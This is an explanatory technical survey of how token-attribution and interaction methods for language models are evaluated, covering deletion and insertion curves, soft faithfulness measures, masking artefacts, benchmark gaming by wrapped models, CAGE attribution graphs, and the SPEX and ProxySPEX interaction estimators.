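Attribution methods score tokens without selecting them, so the tester must also decide how many top-scoring tokens to count. ERASER averages each measure over several cut-offs, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) calls this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

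To make a deletion curve, the tester masks the tokens one after another, highest score first, and plots the output at each step. An insertion curve starts with everything masked and reveals the tokens in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

These checks can disagree about which of two methods is better. Suppose a sentiment model reads the review "excellent, not boring" and responds to masked versions of it as follows:

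| Words left visible | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| "excellent" | 0.92 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "boring" | 0.10 |
| "excellent", "not" | 0.90 |
| "excellent", "boring" | 0.50 |
| "not", "boring" | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.95 |

Method A ranks the words "excellent", "not", "boring". Method B ranks them "not", "excellent", "boring".

| Check | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
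| Comprehensiveness of the top word (higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.45 | B |
| Sufficiency of the top word (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.55 | A |
| Mean height of the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.51 | B |
| Mean height of the insertion curve (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.69 | A |

Removing "not" does the most damage to the prediction because "boring" then counts against the film, but "not" is useless by itself. "Excellent" is enough to produce the prediction alone, though the prediction also survives without it because "not boring" remains. "Not" therefore ranks first when words are scored by removing them, while "excellent" ranks first when each word is tested alone, and neither ranking is a mistake.

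The ranking of real methods also depends on which curve is used. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports both curves for Llama-3.1-8B on three classification datasets. On average, Value Zeroing, which zeroes a token's internal representation and measures the effect, did best on deletion. DeepLIFT, which is related to the gradient methods and compares the input with a reference, did best on insertion.

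### Soft checks and the amount of text they keep

Cutting a ranking at a fixed point ignores most of the information in the scores. Zhao and Shan (2024), whose work Huang and Chan build on, proposed soft versions that treat each score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token $i$. For each token the tester draws $e_i$, which is 1 with probability $s_i$ and 0 otherwise, and feeds the model $e_i x_i$ in place of the embedding $x_i$. The tester then measures how far the model's next-token distribution has moved from the original, using the Hellinger distance:

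$$H(P,P')=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[\sum_v\big(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when tokens survive with probability $s_i$, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they survive with probability $1-s_i$. The soft measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0},$$

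for sufficiency and comprehensiveness respectively. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that these measures favor methods that give large scores. On average, the share of tokens kept in the sufficiency test equals the average score. Suppose two methods rank four tokens in the same order, but one gives them scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The test keeps an average of 1.2 tokens for the first method and 3 for the second, and a model's output usually stays closer to the original when the model is given more of the prompt.

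The effect was large on IMDb film reviews with Llama:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

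Random scores came second, which should disqualify the measure for comparing methods.

Their remedy is to choose a share $\pi$ of tokens to keep and raise each method's scores to whatever power $\alpha$ makes them average $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. In the four-token example with $\pi=0.3$, the first method's scores stay as they are. The second method's scores must be raised to a power of about 4.6, which turns them into 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, and both methods now keep 1.2 tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

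With retention fixed, the IMDb ranking on sufficiency nearly reversed. Attention and Value Zeroing moved from the bottom to the top two places on both Llama and Mistral, and random scores dropped to last. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine methods on both models.

Grad-ELLM did have the highest average for comprehensiveness on both models, but I would not read much into that.

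Grad-ELLM's lead on one of the two models comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which Soft-NC scores went as high as 2.4. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth on that model. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on these same checks, while most rival methods ran with default settings.

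Fixing retention did not make the comprehensiveness check very discriminating either. On each model, random scores still averaged higher than at least two real methods. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

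They also ran the checks with the attention weights frozen at their values from the unmasked prompt. Like CP-LRP, this version ignores a token's effect on the attention weights and measures only the content the token supplies. A method can do well on one version and badly on the other, so a report should state which one it used.

### Masked text is unlike the training data

Every check described so far is open to the out-of-distribution objection: the output may change because masked text is unlike the text the model was trained on. This is also why masking tends to fail Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. The soft versions were meant to reduce the problem, but Huang and Chan define them so that each sample still sets whole token vectors to zero, and they acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

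In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that masked text is easy to recognise. They trained BERT classifiers to tell whether an input was a full text, only the top-scoring tenth of its tokens, or the text without that tenth. For masked inputs, the classifiers also had to identify which label the model had predicted. They were right 91% to 94% of the time for three attribution methods on film reviews. If a small network can learn the difference this accurately, a large model may well respond to it too.

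Their results also show how little a sufficiency test can reveal. Keeping only a random tenth of a film review lowered the model's confidence by 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the tenth that attention ranked highest and 0.08 for the tenth from integrated gradients. Random selection scored better than both methods, probably because a tenth of a long review still contains several telling words. Comprehensiveness separated the methods better, with drops of 0.01 for random tokens, 0.18 for attention and 0.26 for integrated gradients.

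Researchers have tried to fix the problem by retraining. Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed the top-scoring features from both the training and test data, then trained a new model on what was left. The new model has been trained on inputs like the ones it is tested on, but as Hsia and colleagues object, it is no longer the model that needed explaining. Hase and colleagues (2021) proposed adding randomly masked examples to the original training data, which only helps if the model has not been trained yet.

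Training an evaluator on masked text doesn't solve every problem. In the EVAL-X benchmark, a separate evaluator model trains on randomly masked texts and then has to recover the label from the highlighted tokens alone. Hsia and colleagues scored well on it by taking the model's predicted label and highlighting the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. With 10 words the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, and with 100 words it matched the full model's 92.5%. Apart from the predicted label, these highlights used no information about the model.

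For a model that is already trained, the most practical way to address the strangeness of altered text is to repeat the check with several replacements, such as deletion, a placeholder and a plausible substitute word, and to include random masks of the same size. If the method beats random masking with every replacement, strange text is a less likely explanation for its advantage.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

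Hsia and colleagues used their classifiers to build a wrapper around an ordinary model. When the classifier recognises a full text, the wrapper passes it to the original model. When it recognises the top-scoring tokens alone, the wrapper outputs full confidence in the label, and when it recognises the text without those tokens, the wrapper outputs zero confidence. The predictions and highlights for normal texts stay the same, but the benchmark scores rise greatly.

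The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's F1, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4. Random highlights with the wrapper scored 0.65, while the best method without it, the surrogate method LIME, scored 0.38. Under Hsia and colleagues' sign convention, higher sufficiency is better, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency can add up to at most 1. On BoolQ, the wrapper raised LIME's score from 0.16 to 1.00.

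Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, and a tester who compares several methods on one fixed model doesn't have to worry about it. It matters when developers compete on these scores with their own models, as they do on ERASER. It also exposes a gap in the logic of the checks, because two models can behave identically on every natural text and still get very different scores. The scores depend on behaviour that no user will see.

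### Repeated instructions

Long prompts often include repeated text. Suppose a prompt contains "Answer in French" twice, and the model answers in French with probability 0.9 if at least one copy is present and 0.1 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, because removing one copy leaves the probability at 0.9. Shapley values give each copy 0.4. An analyst who read only the leave-one-out scores would conclude that the instruction had no effect.

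The masking checks have the same problem. If the tester removes only the top-ranked sentence, comprehensiveness is 0 whichever copy that is, because the other copy remains. If the tester removes the top two sentences, comprehensiveness is 0.8 for a ranking that puts both copies first, and 0 for a ranking that puts one copy first and an irrelevant sentence second.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repetition should not earn a piece of text more credit. They propose scoring each unit of the prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, by its conditional mutual information with the output:

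$$\Delta_i=I(C_i;\,T\mid C_{\setminus i}).$$

$\Delta_i$ is the information that unit $C_i$ adds about the output $T$ when all the other units are known. The final score for each unit is its $\Delta_i$ divided by the sum of $\Delta_i$ over all units.

The formula gives both copies of an exactly repeated statement a score of zero. Sengupta and colleagues state this in a corollary, but they want the first copy to keep the credit and the second to get almost none. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, but adding an exact copy of a unit reduces that unit's score to zero.

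Their experiments don't support the proposal. In a test on 20 question-answering examples, they measured how much each method split credit among duplicates, where lower is better. Attention scored 0.29, the new method 0.50 and a perturbation method 0.73. Elsewhere they report values between 0.06 and 0.10 for the new method on the same measure. In another test, on 30 examples with GPT-2, the new method gave the same results as leave-one-out.

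In one example, the perturbation method gave 92% of the credit to the question, while the new method gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues count this as an improvement because removing the question disrupts the output regardless of the evidence. But an answer depends on the question in the sense that a different question would change it.

They score explanations only when the added text leaves the output unchanged, and they treat any change in the scores as instability. This seems wrong when the added text repeats an instruction. Deleting the original instruction would have changed the answer before the duplication, but it doesn't afterwards because the copy remains. The dependence on that sentence has changed even though the output hasn't, so a faithful score should change too. It would be better to mask all copies together and report one score for the group, which their framework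 also allows.

### Scores that ignore the model's weights

An older check is much easier to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroyed what the classifiers had learned, yet the heat maps of some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed, because they mostly showed edges in the image. If a method's scores stay the same after the trained weights are replaced, they can't explain what the model learned.

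Passing this test proves little, since scores drawn at random would change too. But failing it is serious, and a method can fail it while doing very well on masking checks. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had models write short biographies from lists of facts. One baseline scored each fact by how closely its wording matched the output sentence. This baseline never uses the model, so it would give the same scores for the same facts and sentence even if the model's weights were random.

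Rezaee and colleagues measured how much of the sentence's log-likelihood remained with only the chosen facts and subtracted how much remained without them. With Llama-3.1-8B, this difference was 0.725 for string matching, the largest of the eight methods that needed no access to the model's internals. The next best, a version of LIME, had 0.421.

They then had the model write a new biography from the altered list of facts, and used another model to judge whether the new text still implied the original sentence. String matching fell to 0.060 on this measure, sixth of the eight methods. They prefer this measure because methods that compute their scores from log-likelihoods have an unfair advantage when the test also uses log-likelihoods.

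String matching scores high without examining the model. Models that turn facts into prose copy much of the wording, so overlap in wording does predict which facts the model needs to produce the exact sentence.

### Attribution graphs for written reasoning

Masking checks are also the main evidence for newer methods that explain chains of thought. Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that many methods credit the prompt only for its direct effect on the answer. These methods give the prompt too little credit when it determines the first reasoning step and that step determines the answer. The paper's framework, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), also counts this indirect effect.

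CAGE first uses any ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the model's own text. For each generated sentence, it sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is sentence $j$'s share of the total score for sentence $i$.

Suppose step 1 gets 0.8 from prompt sentence P1 and 0.2 from P2, and the answer gets 0.1 from P1, 0.3 from P2 and 0.6 from step 1. Direct scores alone make P2 three times as important as P1. CAGE passes the 0.6 back through step 1:

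$$\text{P1}: 0.1+0.6\times0.8=0.58,\qquad \text{P2}: 0.3+0.6\times0.2=0.42.$$

P1 now matters more. With more steps, CAGE adds up the products along every path from the prompt to the answer. The matrix $A^2$ holds the paths with two links, $A^3$ those with three, and so on, and the total is

$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because links only run forwards in the text.

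CAGE discards negative scores, so its graph doesn't show when a sentence made the answer less likely. It also normalises the scores for each step to add up to one, so a step that barely depends on anything earlier gets the same total as one that depends heavily on earlier text. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a reading of the model's internal computation.

Researchers tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama and two Qwen models, using school mathematics, questions that need several facts, and a task of repeating facts from a list. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. They compared each attribution method with CAGE's graph to the same method without it.

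CAGE won all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11%, 16% and 11% across three sets of 40. The 40% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, in which CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. This test measures whether the scores are spread fairly evenly over the sentences needed to solve a mathematics problem. It relies on human judgment of which sentences are needed, so it partly measures plausibility.

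A record of 120 to 0 is good evidence that adding indirect influence improves the order in which to delete prompt sentences. But the comparisons aren't independent, because each deletion run supplies two, one for the plain curve and one for a variant that also accounts for the size of the scores. The winning margins range from tiny (0.184 against 0.185) to substantial (0.230 against 0.305). Walker and Ewetz ran only deletion tests, with a single kind of replacement, so CAGE might do less well on insertion or with natural substitutes.

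The wins also don't confirm the links inside the graph, because deleting prompt sentences tests only the totals that reach the prompt, and many different graphs have the same totals. Testing whether the answer gets 0.6 of its influence from step 1 would require altering step 1 and seeing how the answer changes.

### What a passed check establishes

A deletion curve for a 20-token prompt includes only 21 of the more than one million possible ways to mask it, and the ranking being tested determines which 21. The curve also depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same curve as scores of 300, 2 and 1, so a good curve doesn't show that the scores predict the size of any effect. A surrogate's fit to the model's outputs on random masks, usually reported as R², tests that more directly.

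Passing the check supports a prediction about one kind of masking. For CAGE, the prediction is that, on similar prompts, replacing the sentences CAGE scores highest with end-of-sequence tokens will make the original output less likely faster than replacing those ranked highest by the same method's direct scores. Researchers need to test other replacements separately, as they do when they ablate internal components. The prediction also doesn't reveal the mechanism, as string matching shows. To find out whether scores point to the right mechanism, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know, for example because they planted a shortcut in it during training.

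## Finding and checking interactions between tokens

Two tokens interact if their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the name "Rodney" supports the verdict because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and a list of individual token scores can't show that match.

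An analyst finds interactions by comparing the model's outputs on many masked versions of one prompt. Let $v(S)$ again be the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are visible. The function $v$ has one value for every possible mask, and the methods below either describe it exactly or approximate it. Most of them use only inputs and outputs, so several different internal mechanisms could produce any interaction they find.

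### The interaction in "never fails"

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the phrase "never fails" as an example of what Shapley values miss. In the invented scores from earlier, the sentiment was 0 with both words masked, −1 with only "never" visible, −2 with only "fails" visible and 2 with both visible. If the words acted separately, showing both would give −1 − 2 = −3. The model gives 2, so the interaction is 5:

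$$m(\{\text{never, fails}\})=2-(-1)-(-2)+0=5.$$

This quantity is the Möbius interaction. For a set $T$ of any size, it is the output with exactly $T$ visible minus everything that the smaller subsets of $T$ already account for:

$$m(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T).$$

The second formula rebuilds the output for any mask by adding the terms whose tokens are all visible. Here the terms are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 5 for the pair.

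A negative interaction often indicates redundancy. In the prompt that contained "Answer in French" twice, either copy alone was enough, so the Möbius interaction of the two copies is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8.

Whether tokens interact also depends on which output quantity is measured. Suppose each of two words raises the log-odds of an answer by 2, starting from 0, and together they raise it by 4. The effects add, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The probability of the answer is about 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone and 0.98 with both. In probabilities, the interaction is therefore −0.28, because probabilities can't go above 1.

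### How much of the variation the pair explains

The Möbius terms reproduce every output, but they don't directly show how much of the output's variation comes from the pair. For that, analysts use the Fourier coefficients of $v$. With $n$ tokens, they are

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

Each coefficient is an average over all masks, with a minus sign for each mask that leaves an odd number of the tokens in $T$ visible.

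| Coefficient | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word (the mean output) | (0 − 1 − 2 + 2) / 4 | −0.25 |
| "never" | (0 + 1 − 2 − 2) / 4 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | (0 − 1 + 2 − 2) / 4 | −0.25 |
| The pair | (0 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 | 1.25 |

To recover an output, the analyst reverses the sign of each coefficient whose set contains an odd number of visible tokens, then adds up all the coefficients. With only "never" visible, this gives −0.25 + 0.75 − 0.25 − 1.25 = −1, the correct output.

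The squares of all the coefficients except the mean add up to the variance of the output over the four masks, which is 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 1.5625 = 2.1875. An additive surrogate has no term for the pair, so even the best one, which gets the mean and the two single-word coefficients right, explains only 0.625 / 2.1875, or about 29% of the variance. This is the earlier regression with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 that missed every score by 1.25. Adding a term for the pair explains the other 71% and removes the errors.

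Shapley values follow from the Fourier coefficients too:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

The sum includes only sets with an odd number of tokens, so the pair's coefficient of 1.25, the largest of the four, does not affect either word's Shapley value.

Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients to Möbius terms because measurement noise affects them less. Computing a Möbius interaction among five tokens means adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate, while a Fourier coefficient averages over all masks. Comparing published coefficients requires checking the sign convention, since some formulas mark the visible tokens and others the masked ones. Switching between the two reverses the sign of every coefficient for a set with an odd number of tokens.

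### Interactions depend on the rest of the text

In a longer text, the interaction between two tokens can change with what else is visible. The review "excellent, not boring" shows this. With "excellent" masked, the interaction between "not" and "boring" is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.80. With "excellent" visible, it is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.50 + 0.92 = 0.47. Written for a set $S$ and a context $T$ of other visible tokens, the calculation is

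$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

An interaction index turns these context-dependent values into one number by averaging them. The indices in common use differ in the weights:

| Index | Contexts that count | "not" and "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius | Only the one with everything else masked | 0.80 |
| Shapley–Taylor (pairs as the largest sets) | All, with more total weight on those that show fewer tokens | 0.69 |
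| Shapley interaction | All, with the same total weight for each number of visible tokens | 0.635 |
| Banzhaf interaction | All, with the same weight for each context | 0.635 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices agree here because there is only one other word, but they can differ a lot in a long prompt. The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every way of masking the other words. In a 500-word text, nearly all of these masks leave about half of the other words visible, so the index mostly describes how the pair acts in half-masked text. The Shapley index also gives substantial weight to masks that leave nearly all or nearly none of the other words visible. Two further indices, Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley, are the coefficients of the best-fitting surrogate that includes all interactions up to a chosen size. They differ from each other in the same way in how they weight the masks.

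The Banzhaf interaction equals $(-2)^{|T|}F(T)$, which for "never fails" is 4 × 1.25 = 5. The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has $-2F(T)$ instead, which is correct only for single tokens and would give −2.5 here.

### Why analysts can't test every combination

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. Computing an interaction index exactly requires the model's output for all $2^{1000}$ ways of masking the words. Regression requires fewer masked inputs but still has to fit a coefficient for each candidate interaction. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier benchmarks for interaction methods stopped at about 20 input pieces.

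For short inputs, enumerating every pair is still reasonable. An input of sixty sentences has only 1,770 pairs, and a LASSO regression can fit a Fourier coefficient for each. Kang and colleagues say this usually fits better than Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shapley.

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, is designed to find interactions in long inputs. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few tokens. Under these assumptions, it has to find a handful of large Fourier coefficients among a huge number of tiny ones. SPEX chooses the masks in advance so that it can identify the large coefficients from the outputs.

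### How SPEX finds interactions

SPEX first draws eight random sets of tokens. Each of the 256 possible selections of these sets defines a mask, in which a token is visible if it belongs to an odd number of the selected sets. SPEX then runs the model with each mask.

These outputs are far too few to determine every coefficient. A Fourier transform of them gives 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full function goes into one of those sums, which is called aliasing in signal processing. In a small example with "never fails", a single set contains both words, so there are two masks, one showing neither word and one showing both. Half the sum of the two outputs is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, which equals the mean's coefficient plus the pair's, −0.25 + 1.25. Half their difference is (0 − 2) / 2 = −1, the sum of the two single-word coefficients.

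To separate coefficients that share a sum, SPEX shifts the masks. A shift reverses the visibility of certain tokens in every mask, which reverses the sign of each coefficient whose set contains an odd number of those tokens. Shifting "never" in the example gives one mask that shows only "never" and one that shows only "fails". Their outputs average −1.5, which is the mean, −0.25, minus the pair's coefficient, 1.25. The unshifted masks gave the sum of the same two values, 1, so the two results are enough to work out both values.

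If only a few interactions matter in a long text, most of the 256 sums should contain at most one large coefficient. Shifting one token at a time would reveal which tokens belong to that coefficient's interaction, since the sum changes sign only when the shifted token is one of them. But a 900-word text would need 900 shifts. SPEX instead shifts groups of tokens, chosen with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. The sum changes sign if the interaction contains an odd number of tokens from the group, and keeps its sign if the number is even. In a 900-word text, 50 of these group shifts are enough to identify any interaction of up to five tokens.

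An error-correcting code helps because the smaller coefficients in each sum act as noise and can make some signs wrong. In the basic version, decoding succeeds if the number of tokens in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A pair can therefore be decoded with up to three wrong signs, while a five-token interaction needs every sign to be right. SPEX also uses a softer version of the decoder, which treats signs as unreliable when the measured value was close to zero.

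Sometimes two large coefficients fall into the same sum. SPEX therefore repeats the procedure with three different draws of the eight random sets. Suppose interactions A and B share a sum in one draw, but A is alone in another. The algorithm decodes A where it is alone, estimates its size and subtracts it from the sum it shares with B. It can then decode B. The algorithm repeats this step, called message passing, until it finds nothing new.

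For texts of 467 to 973 words, SPEX runs the model 39,168 times per input, using 3 draws, 256 masks per draw and 51 versions of each mask (50 shifted and one unshifted). The main experiments used between 16,128 and 43,008 runs per input. No run depends on another's result, so they can all be done in parallel.

### What SPEX gains over additive scores

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. They used it to explain the outputs of DistilBERT, a small classifier that processes text in both directions, on film reviews. They also used it to explain the outputs of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The input pieces were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks.

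They call their main measure faithfulness, but it is specifically the surrogate's R² on random masks:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\hat v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2},$$

where $\hat v$ is the surrogate and $\bar v$ the mean output. They estimated it from 10,000 new masks per input. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and always guessing the mean gives 0. In "never fails", the additive surrogate has an R² of 0.29.

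| Task | Input length | Best additive surrogate | All pairs included | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | too many | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too many | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too many | 0.63 |
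| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | too many | 0.48 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | too many | 0.55 |

SPEX beat the best additive surrogate in every group, by 0.04 to 0.49, which is good evidence that these models' responses to masking are not additive. Where simple enumeration was possible, SPEX did little or no better, so the main reason to use SPEX is that it still works on long inputs. It left 29% of the variance unexplained on the longest reviews and about half on DROP.

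They also used each surrogate to choose which pieces to remove to change the output most, then removed them and ran the model. On long inputs, removing the pieces chosen with SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen with the additive methods. This test still relies on masking, but it depends less on how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on half-masked text.

### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

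Tens of thousands of runs per input take too much compute for many models. ProxySPEX, from mostly the same researchers, needs fewer runs because it also assumes that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones that matter. For example, if the triple "never", "fails" and "impress" matters, some of its pairs and single words probably do too.

The procedure starts with ordinary random masks and the model's outputs on them. It then trains gradient boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. A decision tree splits the masks by whether a particular token is visible, keeps splitting each group by other tokens, and predicts one value for each final group. Boosting adds up many such trees, each trained on the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

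ProxySPEX then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees by working upwards from the final groups. At each split on a token, it takes the coefficients from the "masked" branch and the "visible" branch. Half their sum stays with the same set of tokens, and half their difference goes to the set with the splitting token added. A single tree can represent "never fails" exactly:

- In the branch where "never" is masked, the outputs are 0 without "fails" and −2 with it. This gives a mean of −1 and a coefficient of 1 for "fails".
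- In the branch where "never" is visible, the outputs are −1 and 2. This gives a mean of 0.5 and a coefficient of −1.5 for "fails".
- At the top, half the sums are −0.25 and −0.25, for the overall mean and "fails". Half the differences are −0.75 and 1.25, for "never" and the pair.

These are the same four coefficients as before. In practice the trees produce very many coefficients, most of them tiny, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, keeping about 200 was enough to match the R² of the full set. As an optional last step, ProxySPEX refits the coefficients it kept to the model's outputs by regression.

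Trees suit the hierarchy assumption because they are built one split at a time. If "never" has some effect of its own, a tree will split on it and can then fit a different effect for "fails" in each branch. If only the pair had a coefficient, the four outputs would be 1.25, −1.25, −1.25 and 1.25. Splitting on either word alone would then leave an average of zero on both sides, so the split would not reduce the error. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that boosted trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten random five-token interactions and no smaller ones.

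The experiments covered film reviews of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA passages of 64 to 128 sentences, DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, and captioned images. The number of masks was $\alpha\, n\log_2 n$, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, which ranges from 768 runs for 64 sentences at $\alpha = 2$ to 36,864 for 512 words at $\alpha = 8$. ProxySPEX's R² was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of an additive LASSO surrogate. On the reviews and the images, ProxySPEX also matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The speedup was smaller, roughly threefold on the reviews and fivefold on the images, because training the trees also takes time.

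The paper's main text lists two 8-billion-parameter Llama models for HotpotQA and DROP, but its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 for both datasets.

SPEX looks much weaker in this comparison than in its own paper. It was competitive with the additive LASSO only at the larger query budgets, and even at the largest it identified more influential pieces than LASSO only on film reviews. The two papers don't really contradict each other, because the original SPEX experiments used many more runs. For HotpotQA passages of 64 to 127 sentences, they used at least 27,648, whereas the largest budget in the later comparison was about 7,000. SPEX is probably a poor choice when only a few thousand runs are possible.

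### The proxy's interactions and the model's

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, and these may differ from the interactions of the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, try to correct for this with a method called ProxySHAP. Interaction indices are linear, so the model's interactions equal those of the proxy plus those of the leftover difference between model and proxy:

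$$\phi_S(v)=\phi_S(\hat v)+\phi_S(v-\hat v).$$

ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly from the trees. It estimates the second from the outputs it has already collected.

They also tested the estimates more directly than with R², by comparing them on small inputs with exact interactions calculated from every possible mask. Across 54 datasets, including many tabular ones and some language tasks, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Some of the tabular models were boosted trees, which may favour a tree proxy, but ProxySHAP also had lower error on transformers and other models.

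The correction is of limited use for long prompts. Its variance can grow with $n^{k-1}$ for interactions among $k$ tokens in an input of $n$ tokens, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 pieces. For triples in a 500-word text, $n^{k-1}$ is 250,000, and the number of masks would have to be far above that. Without the correction, the analyst has only the proxy's interactions and has to rely on the proxy predicting the model well.

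### What R² on random masks measures

A surrogate with a high R² gives some information about interactions, because the squared errors in its Fourier coefficients add up to its mean squared error over all masks. If R² is 0.71, any interaction it missed accounts for at most 29% of the variance. The smaller interactions on its list could easily be wrong, because errors of that size fit within the 29%.

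Random masks keep each piece with a probability of one half. For a 500-word review, nearly every mask leaves between 200 and 300 words visible. R² therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's response to text with about half of its words missing, which is very unlike the model's training data. The masks almost never remove only one or two words, but a user who asks why the model liked the complete review usually cares more about small changes like these.

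This R² also favours methods that fit their surrogate to random masks. SPEX, ProxySPEX and LASSO all do so, while Shapley values serve a different purpose. In the SPEX experiments, the R² of Shapley values was often negative and fell to −17.31 on the longest reviews. But a negative R² can result from the surrogate's starting value rather than its token scores, as "never fails" shows. If we add the Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5, to the fully masked output of 0, the four predictions are 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 2, and R² is −0.43. If we start from −1.25 instead, as the best additive surrogate does, R² rises to 0.29, although the token scores haven't changed.

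A fair comparison would give every additive method a fitted constant. The comparison with LASSO is more informative than the one with Shapley values, because LASSO has the same target and lacks only the interaction terms.

### How well the assumptions hold

Kang and colleagues cite several earlier studies for the claim that few interactions matter, and offer the surrogates from their own experiments as further support. On reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX found 82 non-zero coefficients on average, and these terms explained 71% of the variance. The explained variance is stronger evidence than the tiny share of possible interactions that SPEX used, because any list short enough to store would be a similarly tiny share.

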